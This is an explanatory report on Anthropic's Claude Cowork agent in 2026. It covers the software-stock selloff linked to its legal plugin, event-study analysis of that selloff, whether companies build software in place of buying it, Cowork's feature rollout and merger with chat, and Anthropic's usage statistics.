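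Thomson Reuters published its results the same day. Analysts asked its chief executive, Steve Hasker, how the company would protect its legal business, and its shares fell almost 6 per cent in New York, according to Balakrishnan's *Thomson Reuters shares plunge as it defends AI strategy* (2026).

On Friday the iShares fund rose, after losing 12 per cent in four days, as some investors decided software shares had become cheap enough to buy. Thomson Reuters still ended the week 20 per cent lower in Toronto, its worst week ever, and the software makers HubSpot, Atlassian and Zscaler each lost more than 16 per cent. By that evening, S&P's North American software index had fallen more than 20 per cent since the start of the year, while the S&P 500 was flat, according to Struta (2026) of S&P Global.

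In the following week investors also sold shares in other industries that they thought AI could automate, including insurance and estate agency. Reuters' *From software to real estate, U.S. sectors under the grip of AI* (2026) called this the "AI scare trade".

Two more Anthropic announcements moved shares later in the month, both involving Claude Code rather than Cowork. On Friday 20 February the company introduced Claude Code Security, which looks for weaknesses in a program's code and suggests fixes. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike closed almost 8 per cent lower and Cloudflare a little over 8 per cent. JFrog, which helps companies manage and distribute their software, lost nearly 25 per cent. On Monday 23 February CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each lost around 11 per cent, according to *AI-Driven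 Code Analysis* (2026) from the American think tank CSIS.

That Monday, Anthropic also published a blog post about COBOL, an old programming language that many banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM's mainframe computers. Anthropic said Claude Code could do much of the slow work of finding out how a COBOL system works, so that teams could modernise it "in quarters instead of years". IBM's shares fell 13.2 per cent, their largest one-day loss since October 2000, according to *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (Thomas, 2026).

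Late on Sunday, Citrini Research published an imagined future in which AI badly disrupts the economy. The post spread widely and also contributed to Monday's falls in software shares, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Deeper Into Knowledge Work* (2026).

### The partial rebound on 24 February

On Tuesday 24 February, Anthropic announced new Cowork plugins and connectors, many made with other companies, in a livestream for business customers called *The Briefing* (Anthropic, 2026). LegalZoom and FactSet, whose shares had fallen sharply on 3 February, were among the companies with new connectors, and the London Stock Exchange Group and S&P Global had built plugins, according to Benzinga (2026). Docusign (2026) said its customers could now create, review, send and manage agreements by typing requests in Cowork.

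Thomson Reuters, which Anthropic named as a user of agents built on its models, rose 11.8 per cent. FactSet gained 6.3 per cent, Salesforce 4.2 per cent and the iShares software fund 2.4 per cent. These figures come from Fintool's *Software Stocks Stage Relief Rally as Anthropic Pivots from Disruption to Partnership* (2026), an article credited to an AI agent. Deep News' *Anthropic Eases AI Fears, Sparking Major Rebound in Battered U.S. Stocks* also reported gains at Thomson Reuters and FactSet, and quoted Adam Crisafulli of the research firm Vital Knowledge, who summed up Anthropic's message as "we are here to help, not harm".

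The change was partly in emphasis. In January Anthropic had already described a sales plugin that connected to a company's customer database, and its legal plugin came with connections to Slack and Microsoft 365. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* nevertheless contrasts the new plugins, which connect to other companies' software, with earlier ones that bypassed it. The February announcement was more definite because it named partners, including companies whose shares investors had been selling.

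The rebound recovered only a small part of the losses. A share that falls 15.83 per cent must rise 18.8 per cent to regain its old price, and Thomson Reuters had fallen further since 3 February. S&P's software and services index lost 25 per cent between 12 January and 23 February, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, so it needed to gain about 33 per cent to recover.

The table gives the main price changes. Those for single days are closing figures where the sources provide them.

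| Date (2026) | Security | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 12 January | Intuit | −16% | The Decoder |
| Week of 12 January | Adobe and Salesforce | More than −11% each | The Decoder |
| Start of year to mid-January | Morgan Stanley's subscription-software group | −15% | The Decoder |
| January | S&P North American software index | −15% | Bloomberg |
| 3 February | Thomson Reuters | −15.83% | CNN |
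| 3 February | LegalZoom | −19.68% | CNN |
| 3 February | RELX | −14% | CNN |
| 3 February | Wolters Kluwer | About −13% | Reuters |
| 3 February | iShares software fund | −4.6% | Easton and colleagues |
| 3 February | Goldman Sachs software group | −6% | Easton and colleagues |
| 4 February | Indian IT index | −5.8% | Lee and Salve |
| 4 February | Infosys | −7.3% | Lee and Salve |
| 5 February | FactSet | −10% | Nolan |
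| 5 February | Thomson Reuters | Almost −6% | Balakrishnan |
| 20 February | CrowdStrike | Almost −8% | SiliconANGLE |
| 23 February | CrowdStrike | About −11% | CSIS |
| 23 February | IBM | −13.2% | Thomas |
| 24 February | Thomson Reuters | +11.8% | Fintool |
| 24 February | iShares software fund | +2.4% | Fintool |

### $285 billion, $300 billion or $830 billion

Reports of the total loss range from $285 billion to almost $1 trillion because they cover different companies and periods. Two of the larger totals come from Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) and Ford and Reinicke's *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (2026).

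| Loss in market value | Companies counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial-services and asset-management companies | 3 February | Easton and colleagues |
| $291 billion | 138 companies in a State Street software fund | 3 February, up to late afternoon | Wirz and Pitcher |
| $611 billion | 164 software, financial-services and asset-management companies | 2 to 6 February | Bloomberg |
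| About $830 billion | S&P 500 software and services index | 28 January to 4 February | Reuters |
| Almost $1 trillion | Companies in the iShares software fund | Seven days to early 5 February | Ford and Reinicke |

The often-repeated $300 billion is probably the $291 billion rounded up. Bloomberg's figure for the same day, $285 billion, is close only by coincidence, because Bloomberg also counted companies such as asset managers. Some retellings confuse the two figures. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, for example, attributes the $285 billion to S&P's software index alone.

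The $830 billion figure is the most likely to mislead, because people often quote it as the loss caused by the plugins. It covers six trading days, starting two days before Anthropic released the plugins. Those days include 29 January, when Microsoft lost $357 billion after its results, more than two-fifths of the total. Reuters reported that the index fell nearly 13 per cent over the six days. ITPro paired the $830 billion with a fall of nearly 5 per cent, but that fall covered only the first part of that week in February.

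The $285 billion lost on 3 February is a better measure of the response to the plugins than Bloomberg's $611 billion, though the smaller figure leaves out companies whose shares fell in India the next day. Bloomberg's figure covers the whole week, including Friday's recovery, but it also reflects the reaction to Opus 4.6 and to several companies' results.

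## Why the shares fell, and whether the fall lasted

Cowork's new plugins probably set off the fall in legal publishers' shares on 3 February. They explain much less of the wider fall in software shares, which began almost four months before Anthropic launched Cowork and had several other causes. By October 2026 American software shares had reached new highs for the year, but the losses that investors feared could take years to appear in companies' results.

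### How an agent could cost software companies money

Investors already feared that agents would let companies pay for fewer software users or write their own replacement programs. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) describes another possibility, that a company asks Claude to do a job, such as reviewing contracts, for which it now buys a specialised program. *Why SaaS stocks have dropped*, by the consultancy Bain, reports that the number of paid seats is already growing more slowly at some software companies as their customers become more efficient.

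Thomas Shipp, head of equity research at the American brokerage LPL Financial, thought Cowork mattered for replacing existing programs, though writing new ones sounds more like a job for Claude Code. He argued in a note quoted by CNN that a tool able to read and edit files would let less technical employees replace their current way of working, which previously took a developer.

Anthropic could compete in legal work with both established publishers and newer companies, such as Legora, that build on models like Anthropic's, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore. Toni Kaplan of Morgan Stanley wrote that the plugin added to investors' fear that Thomson Reuters and RELX would face such competition, though she thought it was too early to judge the product.

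On the morning of 3 February, traders were already attributing the fall in share prices to Anthropic's release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market* (2026). This makes it less likely that the explanation was made up afterwards, as often happens. The losses also fit the explanation, since the release was a legal plugin and the owners of the largest legal databases were among the companies whose shares fell furthest. The evidence is weaker for the week of Cowork's launch, and consists mainly of the timing and enthusiastic posts on social media.

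### Other reasons for the fall

The iShares software fund peaked on 19 September 2025 and had lost roughly 30 per cent by early March, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Cowork can't have caused the losses that came before its launch on 12 January.

The fall before Cowork's launch was probably the smaller part. S&P's software and services index lost 25 per cent between the launch and 23 February. If the fund fell by about as much, it was only about 7 per cent below its peak when Cowork came out. This estimate is rough because the fund and the index contain different companies. The timing also doesn't establish that Cowork caused the later fall. Microsoft, ServiceNow and SAP all lost value in late January after publishing their results, and OpenAI released Frontier, its own system of agents for businesses, in the same period.

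High valuations made the shares more sensitive to bad news. A common textbook formula estimates a share's value by dividing next year's profit by the gap between the return investors want and the growth they expect. Suppose investors want 9 per cent a year and expect profits to grow by 5 per cent a year indefinitely. The gap is 4 per cent, so they will pay 25 times next year's profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 4 per cent, the gap becomes 5 per cent and they will pay only 20 times, a fifth less, even if the company has lost no customers.

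The same change lowers a slow-growing company's share price less. If investors cut their growth forecast from 1 per cent to zero, the price falls from 12.5 times profit to about 11, a loss of 11 per cent. Investors had long bought software companies' shares for growth, so even a small doubt about the distant future could lower their prices a great deal.

Investors were also buying chip makers. A fund of semiconductor shares rose 30 per cent while the software fund lost 30 per cent, and broader technology funds were roughly flat, Advisor Perspectives reported. This suggests that investors moved money within the technology industry. The move to chips is partly connected to the fear of agents, because an investor who expects companies to use far more AI has a reason to buy the chips it runs on and may sell software for the same reason.

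### The argument that investors overreacted

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CNBC that "the markets got it wrong". He argued that companies will still need existing software because agents will use it. An agent that updates a sales record, for example, needs somewhere to keep the record. Huang has an interest in optimism about AI, since Nvidia sells the chips. His argument also doesn't address investors' other worry, that companies would keep their software but pay for fewer seats.

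Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, called the selling "indiscriminate" and "overblown", according to Kahn. Losses spread from legal publishers to lenders and outsourcing firms, which supports his claim that the selling was indiscriminate. Nick Dempsey of Barclays doubted that general AI models could replace expertise in a particular industry, which was the main argument in defence of companies like RELX.

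CNN pointed to Nvidia's recovery as an encouraging precedent. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and capable AI models, but in October it briefly became the first company worth $5 trillion. The comparison has limits because cheaper AI can lead people to use more of it, which raises demand for chips, while a software company gets no such benefit when a customer uses Claude instead of its product.

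Kahn also asked economists and a historian about earlier technologies. American print shops multiplied even though people in the 1980s expected desktop publishing to ruin commercial printers by letting any office design and print its own documents. The number of shops reached a record 62,000 in 1995, and employment in printing peaked at about 680,000 in 1998. Typesetters and other specialists lost their jobs, but cheaper equipment let more people open print shops. Competition then reduced profits, and the industry consolidated.

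This account is more reassuring for people who work in software than for shareholders in software companies. AI could bring many new companies into the industry, as desktop publishing did in printing, and the older ones would then have to lower their prices. That could justify lower share prices even if investors are wrong that software is dying.

Oliver Hart, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Harvard, told Kahn that AI could make customers either more or less likely to build their own software. AI makes it cheaper for a software company to adapt its product to each customer, which gives customers less reason to build their own. But some software companies charge customers to move their data elsewhere, which may push customers to build. Other customers may start building only to get a better price from their supplier.

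Writing a program is only part of its cost. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a common estimate that running, maintaining and improving a business program accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of its lifetime cost. Suppose a program costs $100,000 over its life, including $30,000 to write it. If AI cuts the writing cost by 80 per cent, the company saves $24,000 and still pays $76,000. AI may reduce maintenance costs too, but Klotz warns that AI-written code could be harder to manage. He concludes that the prediction of software's collapse is overstated for most kinds of business program.

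### How an event study works

Economists use event studies to estimate how much of a share's movement was a response to a particular piece of news. They work out how the share would normally have moved, given what the market did that day, and subtract this from its actual movement. The difference is called the abnormal return.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual formula:

abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

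Beta (β) measures how strongly the share moves with the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 typically falls 1.5 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event, here about a year of trading that ends two days before it, so that the event doesn't affect the estimates.

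Thomson Reuters shares fell 15.83 per cent on 3 February, when the S&P 500 fell 0.84 per cent. If the shares normally move in line with the market (a beta of 1) and alpha is zero, the market's fall explains 0.84 percentage points of the loss, leaving an abnormal return of −14.99 per cent. The assumption about alpha makes little difference over one day.

A different beta hardly changes the answer, but a different benchmark does:

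| Benchmark for 3 February | Benchmark's return | Assumed beta | Thomson Reuters' abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.84% | 0.5 | −15.41% |
| S&P 500 | −0.84% | 1 | −14.99% |
| S&P 500 | −0.84% | 1.5 | −14.57% |
| iShares software fund | −4.6% | 1 | −11.23% |
| Goldman Sachs software group | −6% | 1 | −9.83% |

The last two rows show how much further Thomson Reuters fell than software companies in general. They don't give a better estimate of the plugins' effect, because the plugins may have pushed down software companies too. Subtracting the software fund's fall would then remove part of that effect.

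An abnormal return of −15 per cent is too large to be an ordinary day's movement. It shows that something happened to Thomson Reuters that did not happen to the market, but the method can't identify what. The traders' remarks that morning are the main reason to think it was the legal plugin.

The results of a study also depend on which days it covers. Measuring only Friday 30 January, when Anthropic released the plugins, would miss the falls on 3 February, but measuring the whole of the following week would include any effect of the Claude Opus 4.6 launch and Thomson Reuters' own results, both on 5 February. The January fall is even harder to analyse, because it built up over three weeks in which several large software companies published results.

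### Two event studies from 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply this method to AI news. Neither tests 12 January or 3 February.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied 31 companies around three dates: 27 January, when Anthropic held a webinar about Claude Code for IT services firms; 24 February, the day after its post about COBOL; and 5 March, when it published research on AI and jobs. Eight of the companies, including IBM and Accenture, earn money from maintaining or modernising old computer systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies, which Gong used as the benchmark.

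The table gives the average abnormal return in each group over three trading days, from the day before the event to the day after.

| Event | IT service companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | −2.22% | −0.97% |
| 24 February | −6.39% | −2.61% |
| 5 March | −0.04% | −3.06% |

Gong also measured the February event from 24 February, the day after the COBOL post. The service companies' average loss then shrank from 6.39 per cent to 0.92 per cent, so most of it came on 23 February, when IBM fell 13.2 per cent. This supports the idea that Anthropic's announcements could move particular shares, but the COBOL post was about Claude Code, not Cowork.

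The study can't show how far software shares fell, because its benchmark consists of Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and Snowflake. If all seven lost 10 per cent in a day and IBM, with a beta of 1, also lost 10 per cent, IBM's abnormal return would be zero. The benchmark companies' average abnormal return is zero by construction. The sample of eight companies is also small, and it provides less evidence than eight independent cases would, since shares in one industry tend to fall together. Gong describes the exercise as exploratory.

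Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used a much larger sample, with usage data for more than 400 AI models from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to the model they choose. For each American company, they estimated how closely its share price followed the growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks. They then compared the fifth of companies with the strongest positive link to AI use with the fifth at the other end, around the dates of 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026.

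From the day of a release to five trading days later, the first group outperformed the second by an average of 1.73 percentage points. The difference was 1.23 points after adjusting for the market's movement, and 0.93 points after also adjusting for features such as company size, profitability and recent share performance. The 0.93-point result is only weakly significant. For 36 releases by other developers, the fully adjusted difference was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

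Investors therefore treated major AI releases as better news for some companies than for others. But the 29 events are model releases, so they include Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February but not Cowork and its plugins, which ran on existing models. An average over 29 events is also weak evidence of how investors reacted to any one of them.

In the same paper, technology companies as a group showed almost no link to AI use, because a strong positive link among chip and infrastructure companies offset a negative one elsewhere in the industry. This matches the split between the chip fund and the software fund. The gap between the paper's two groups of companies was still 0.34 percentage points a week outside the weeks of major releases, compared with 0.60 over the whole period. Investors seem to have changed their minds about AI gradually as well as in response to announcements, which would help explain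 why software shares began falling before Cowork's launch.

### Share prices from March to December

By late March software shares had recovered some of their losses but were still about 8 per cent below their level at the end of January, according to Kahn. S&P's North American software index had lost 15 per cent in January, before investors responded to the plugins, which caused the most dramatic day of the decline. If Kahn's figure describes a similar group of companies, software shares were down about 22 per cent for the year by late March, and about two-thirds of that loss came in January.

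The iShares fund ended the first quarter 24 per cent lower and reached its low point in April. Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, reported on 13 October that a software fund had risen 41 per cent in six months. A fund that has lost 30 per cent needs to gain 43 per cent to return to its peak, so a 41 per cent rise would recover nearly all of the fall since September 2025.

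A week earlier, Jose (2026) had reported in the Reuters article *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that American software shares were at their highest level of the year, and so above their level when Anthropic launched Cowork. Jose attributed this mainly to a sharp rise in expected profits, and several analysts took it as a sign that investors had largely exaggerated the threat from AI.

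The gap between software and chip shares also closed. A Financial Times article republished in Arabic on 26 November reported that the two groups had performed about equally since the start of the year, after a sharp reversal in investors' outlook (Herbert, 2026, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

The recovery shows that investors as a group no longer expected the collapse they had feared in February. It is weaker evidence of what agents will do to software companies, because the same investors had been confident of the opposite eight months earlier, and the higher profits are still only forecasts. An index can also recover while some of its companies do not, especially if it gives more weight to large companies. A fund in which Microsoft counts for far more than LegalZoom can reach a new high while LegalZoom's shareholders still have losses.

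### What company results can show

Revenue can take a long time to fall after customers start leaving, because many have signed contracts that last a year or more. Suppose a legal publisher sells three-year contracts, and a third of them end each year. If one in ten customers leaves when its contract ends, the publisher loses only about 3 per cent of its customers in the first year. Raising prices by 4 per cent for the others would keep revenue growing. The loss would appear in the renewal rate well before it appeared in revenue.

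The best early signs therefore differ between the companies whose shares fell. For Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell subscriptions to legal databases, they are how many law firms and legal departments renew, and at what price. Salesforce charges largely by the user, so its customers could renew but pay for fewer seats. The slower seat growth that Bain describes is an early sign of this kind, though it could also reflect slower hiring by customers.

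Intuit offers a quicker test because many people choose their tax software each year, so a taxpayer who had Claude prepare a return in the spring of 2026 could drop TurboTax immediately. In May Intuit's shares fell again even though its revenue was growing. Investors were still judging the company mainly by what they expected to happen later. The revenue growth is some evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts from February, but Intuit also sells accounting software and other services, so its total revenue can grow while TurboTax loses customers.

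Employment across the industry did not collapse either. American software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, less than 2 per cent below the peak of November 2022, according to *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026). A fall in sales would not reduce employment straight away, but companies that expected to lose many of their customers would probably have cut more jobs by then.

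### Whether companies now build software instead of buying it

Malo and colleagues also collected evidence on whether companies are replacing purchased software with their own. They distinguish between writing a program, having one that works well enough to replace a product, and paying a supplier less. Most of the available evidence is about writing programs.

A company can replace a product by building only the features it needs. Malo and colleagues give the example of a department that pays for a screen recorder but only needs to record, trim and share clips. If 50 people use it at $10 a month each, it costs $6,000 a year. An employee with a coding agent might write a simple version in a few days. The department would then have to test it, host it, keep it secure and fix it when an operating system update breaks it. Building makes sense if all this costs less than $6,000 a year. The decision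 may well be different for a payroll system, where a mistake could leave people unpaid.

The most direct evidence of a change comes from a survey the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries. According to Malo and colleagues, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could build the product or feature with coding agents. That is a large share for such new tools. But the survey counts a company that skipped one $500 feature the same as one that cancelled a $5 million contract, so it can't show how much revenue software companies lost. It also doesn't show whether the homemade tools worked.

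In 2026 the website Stack Overflow asked programmers what they were making. Of 13,338 who build software for use inside their organisation, 77.3 per cent write small scripts and 63 per cent make tools for their team. Only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing paid suppliers, so most in-house programming seems to meet needs that no purchased product was meeting. This is compatible with the other survey, which asked about purchases that an organisation had avoided.

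National spending figures show no shift from buying software to building it. Between 2022 and 2025, software that American companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 per cent of all software investment, while packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent. These figures end before Cowork existed, so they can't show how companies responded to it. The value of in-house software is also based on what companies pay their developers, so it would not change if agents let the same developers write twice as much.

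More recent data come from Malo and colleagues, who counted downloads of individual programs through Homebrew, an installation tool popular with Mac programmers. Yearly installations of the note-taking program Notion rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, and its free competitor AppFlowy reached only 2.4 per cent of that number. Bruno, a free alternative to the programming tool Postman, reached 54 per cent of Postman's installations. Postman's installations also grew, so Bruno may have attracted more new users than it took from Postman. Homebrew's users are mostly technical, and the counts don't measure paid seats.

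Agents can produce a lot of code quickly, but the resulting programs may not be ready for real work. In the autumn of 2026 an open-source project called Craft published 12 programs modelled on products such as Photoshop, Word and Excel, with 2.6 million lines of code after 12 days of public work. At least 61 per cent of the changes credited an AI as co-author. In the project's own plans, nine of the programs were listed as early test versions and three as less finished than that, with a median rating of 50 per cent ready for real work.

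Klotz expects companies to build their own software mainly when it is a simple utility that many suppliers offer, or when it is so specific to the company that it provides a competitive advantage. He thinks they will keep buying heavily regulated systems and those their business can't run without. By his reasoning, the makers of simple tools are at greater risk than the large software companies whose share price falls got most of the attention in February.

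A customer may also gain from AI without building anything. A software company that believes a customer could write a replacement may offer a discount to keep the contract. The customer would still be counted in renewals and installations, and only the price would change. Malo and colleagues therefore suggest looking at prices and seats as well as cancellations. They propose that, if the threat is real, the software companies most at risk should show such pressure by 2031.

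## From research preview to a standard part of Claude

Between February and December 2026, Anthropic turned Cowork from an unfinished Mac program into one that its paying customers could use on almost any device, and then began merging it with Claude's ordinary chat. It also published figures on what people did with Cowork, which give a fair idea of the kinds of work involved but don't measure its quality.

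Most of the dates in this table come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What became possible | Who got it first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Cowork on Windows, standing instructions | All paid plans |
| 24 February | A plugin marketplace and controls for administrators | Team and Enterprise |
| 25 February | Scheduled tasks | Cowork users |
| 17 March | Sending tasks from a phone | Max, then Pro within two days |
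| 23 March | Letting Claude control the screen | Pro and Max |
| 9 April | Cowork without the "research preview" label | All paid plans |
| 7 July | Cowork on the web and on phones | Max |
| August | Cowork in the side panel of Google's Chrome browser | Max and Team |
| 25 August | Memory shared between chat and Cowork | Users of Cowork in the cloud |
| 16 September | Chat and Cowork in one conversation | Pro and Max, gradually |
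| 23 October | Chat and Cowork in one conversation | Enterprise |

### Windows, schedules and the user's screen

The Windows version mattered most for reaching office workers. VentureBeat put Windows' share of desktop computers at roughly 70 per cent, so before this release Cowork had been unavailable on most of them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings its AI agent software Claude Cowork to Windows*, the Windows version had the same features as the Mac one and was still a research preview. VentureBeat dates the release to a Monday, but Anthropic's own post is dated 10 February, which was a Tuesday.

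On the same day, Anthropic added standing instructions, which users don't have to repeat in every request. Global instructions apply to every session, and folder instructions apply only when Claude works in a particular folder. For example, a user might set a global instruction to write in British English, and an instruction for the invoices folder never to rename an invoice already sent to a client. The rules are still text that the model reads, so a folder instruction makes a mistake less likely but not impossible.

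Scheduled tasks let Cowork start work without a new request each time. In an example on Anthropic's product page, Claude builds a marketing report every Monday. It collects the week's website visits and sign-ups through a connector and takes the newsletter and social media numbers from a spreadsheet. It then compares them with the previous week's, marks anything that changed by more than 10 per cent, and saves the slides to a shared drive. The user also asks Claude to list anything it couldn't retrieve. That instruction is worth copying because nobody is watching when the task runs, and if a connector fails, a slide with a gap is much safer than one that repeats last week's number.

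At first these tasks ran on the user's computer, which had to be awake. The same was true of tasks sent from a phone through a feature called Dispatch. Dispatch let the user give Cowork tasks and read the results in one continuing conversation, available on both the phone and the desktop app.

Six days after Dispatch, Anthropic added computer use, which lets Claude work on the user's screen. According to the product page, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen as a last resort, because a direct connection is faster and more precise. For example, Claude would need the screen to use an old accounting program with no connector or web version. In early December the page still described computer use as a research preview.

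Cowork stopped being a research preview on Thursday 9 April 2026, 87 days after its launch. Abdullahi (2026) reported the change the next day in *Anthropic Opens Claude Cowork to All Paid Plans on macOS, Windows*. Pro, Team and Enterprise customers had been able to use Cowork since January, so the announcement changed little for individuals. It mattered more to large companies, whose administrators could now put employees into groups and switch Cowork on for, say, the finance team alone. The new status covered only the Mac and Windows apps, and Anthropic continued to release major additions as previews or test versions.

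### Phones, the web and shared memory

Before July, Cowork stopped working on a task when the user closed their laptop. Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* that sessions could now run on its servers, so a task could continue with no device online. A user could schedule client meeting preparation for 6 am on Monday and find a briefing and a draft email waiting. An employee of the financial software company Ramp described building a client dashboard on his laptop and continuing the session on his phone while he waited for his luggage.

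The web version also made Cowork available to people who couldn't install a desktop app, a common restriction on computers managed by an employer. Anthropic released it first to Max subscribers and extended a temporary doubling of Cowork's usage limits until 5 August.

A phone still can't do everything the desktop app can. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, a session on Anthropic's servers can reach a connected folder only if the user started the session on the desktop or scheduled it, and only while the desktop app is open on the computer that holds the folder. Someone who starts a task from a phone on the train therefore can't have Claude open the receipts folder at home, even if the computer there is switched on. Access to a folder on the user's own machine was the main idea of Cowork in January. By the autumn it was one option among several, and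 after 6 October all new tasks on individual plans ran on Anthropic's servers.

More of the work now involved files and messages in other companies' services. Also on 7 July, Anthropic updated its Microsoft 365 connector, which previously could only search and read. If an organisation's administrators allowed it, the connector could now send email, manage calendars, and create and update files in Microsoft's online storage.

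In August Anthropic turned the side panel of its Chrome extension into a Cowork session. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, a user can start a task in a browser tab and finish it in the desktop or phone app. Since December 2025, the extension had let users teach Claude to repeat a task by recording its steps.

Once Anthropic added shared memory on 25 August, it had removed most of the limitations that early users had listed. One that remained was the barrier between Chat and Cowork.

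### The merger with chat

Until September, users had to choose "Chat" or "Cowork" before sending a request. Hall (2026), in *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people found it frustrating to decide where a task belonged, and that work started in one didn't carry over to the other.

In the merged version, every conversation starts as a chat. For example, a user might ask what a notice period is, get a short answer, and then ask Claude to list the notice periods from 40 supplier contracts in a spreadsheet. Claude works through the files in the same conversation, with the earlier messages as context. Before the merger, the user would have had to open Cowork and explain the background again.

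The merger took effect immediately only for the first accounts, although *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that it was immediate. Anthropic planned to extend the change to Pro and Max over several weeks, and made the merged version generally available to Enterprise customers on 23 October (Anthropic, *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise*, 2026). In early December the product page still described the merged version as "rolling out across plans", with instructions for customers without it to look for Cowork next to Chat.

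Since the merger, Claude rather than the user decides how big a job is. Vonk (2026) points out in *Cowork and chat become one Claude* that Claude also does the job, so nothing independent checks its judgment of the size. A request such as "What happened to sales in March?" might call for two sentences or an hour's analysis. Before the merger, a user could choose Chat to signal that two sentences would do.

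For one person, a wrong guess is usually a small nuisance, since they can stop Claude and ask again. It can still waste some of a subscriber's allowance, which long tasks use up faster. Vonk also found that Anthropic had warned it might measure usage "slightly differently" for accounts with the new version. Anthropic didn't say whether measured usage would be higher or lower, or by how much, so a subscriber who started reaching the limit sooner couldn't tell whether the merger was the reason.

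Some things got worse, at least for a time. Vonk lists several from Anthropic's help page:

- Users couldn't go back to separate Chat and Cowork options.
- Anthropic closed Dispatch to new users, though by then the phone version of Cowork did much of the same job.
- The search function didn't find older Cowork tasks.
- Users couldn't branch a conversation from an earlier point.
- Incognito chats, which Claude doesn't keep in the user's history, still opened in the old version and couldn't create files.

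Anthropic released two related tools on the same day, Claude Docs for documents and Claude Slides for presentations. Docs had no version history at first, and deleting a document permanently removed it for its owner and everyone they had shared it with. That omission was surprising, since the Davidov family had nearly lost their photos seven months earlier.

Anthropic kept the Cowork name, but its meaning became vaguer. It also kept the product page online, with prices, examples and customer quotations, and wrote there that "Claude Cowork is now part of Claude". Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Two Claudes for One!*, described Cowork as becoming "less of a destination and more of a capability". On launch day, Felix Rieseberg had already expected something like this.

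Although some customers had found it hard to choose between two kinds of Claude, Anthropic continued to offer separate products. Claude Code was not part of the merger, and on 21 October, five weeks after announcing it, Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, a new app in which Claude acts as a "proactive agent".

### What people used Cowork for

The most detailed evidence on use is Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), published on 7 July. Anthropic sampled 1.2 million sessions that took place from 11 to 31 May across more than 600,000 organisations. An automated system sorted each session into one of 20 categories of work. Nobody read individual sessions, and Anthropic's analysts saw only the totals.

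| Category | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |
| Personal assistance | 3.8% |
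| Education | 2.4% |
| Meeting intelligence | 1.8% |
| Legal and compliance | 1.3% |
| Customer support | 0.8% |

The remaining seven categories together make up about 4 per cent. The two largest categories overall, which Anthropic calls "the work around the work", account for half of all sessions. They include combining scattered updates into one report, reconciling spreadsheets, and drafting slides and proposals. Many jobs include these tasks, though few people have them as their main responsibility.

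The largest category, business operations, is so large partly because Anthropic's list has no separate categories for marketing, finance or human resources. A checklist for new employees and a reconciliation of the quarter's spending therefore both count as business operations.

Anthropic's claim that more than 90 per cent of use wasn't software development also depends on the categories. It holds if only the 8.7 per cent counts as software development. DevOps, the work of setting up and running the systems that programs need, is also technical, and including it brings the total to 15.7 per cent. About five sixths of the sessions were still for something else, which is decent evidence that people used Cowork for more than programmers' work. It is weaker evidence that people other than programmers used it, because Anthropic classified the task and not the person's job, so a software engineer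 writing a status report counts under office work.

Legal and compliance work made up only 1.3 per cent of what people did with Cowork in May, less than four months after the legal plugin shook the shares of Thomson Reuters and RELX. This doesn't settle whether those companies have reason to worry, because lawyers are a small part of the workforce, a single contract review can be worth far more than a tidy spreadsheet, and some of the documents lawyers handle may appear under other headings.

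The sampling method also limits the results. Anthropic collected up to a fixed number of sessions each hour, and the total works out to about 2,400 an hour. If people started 24,000 sessions in a busy hour and 4,800 in a quiet one, the sample would include one in ten of the first group and half of the second. The sample therefore gives too much weight to work done at quiet times, and it can't show the total number of sessions or whether use was growing.

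Anthropic acknowledges this and a more awkward problem. It began the sample on 11 May because the category shares had shifted around that date, probably because of a change in its labelling system rather than in what people were doing. The exact percentages may therefore depend quite heavily on the labels, but the gap between first and second place is large enough that a good deal of error would not change their order.

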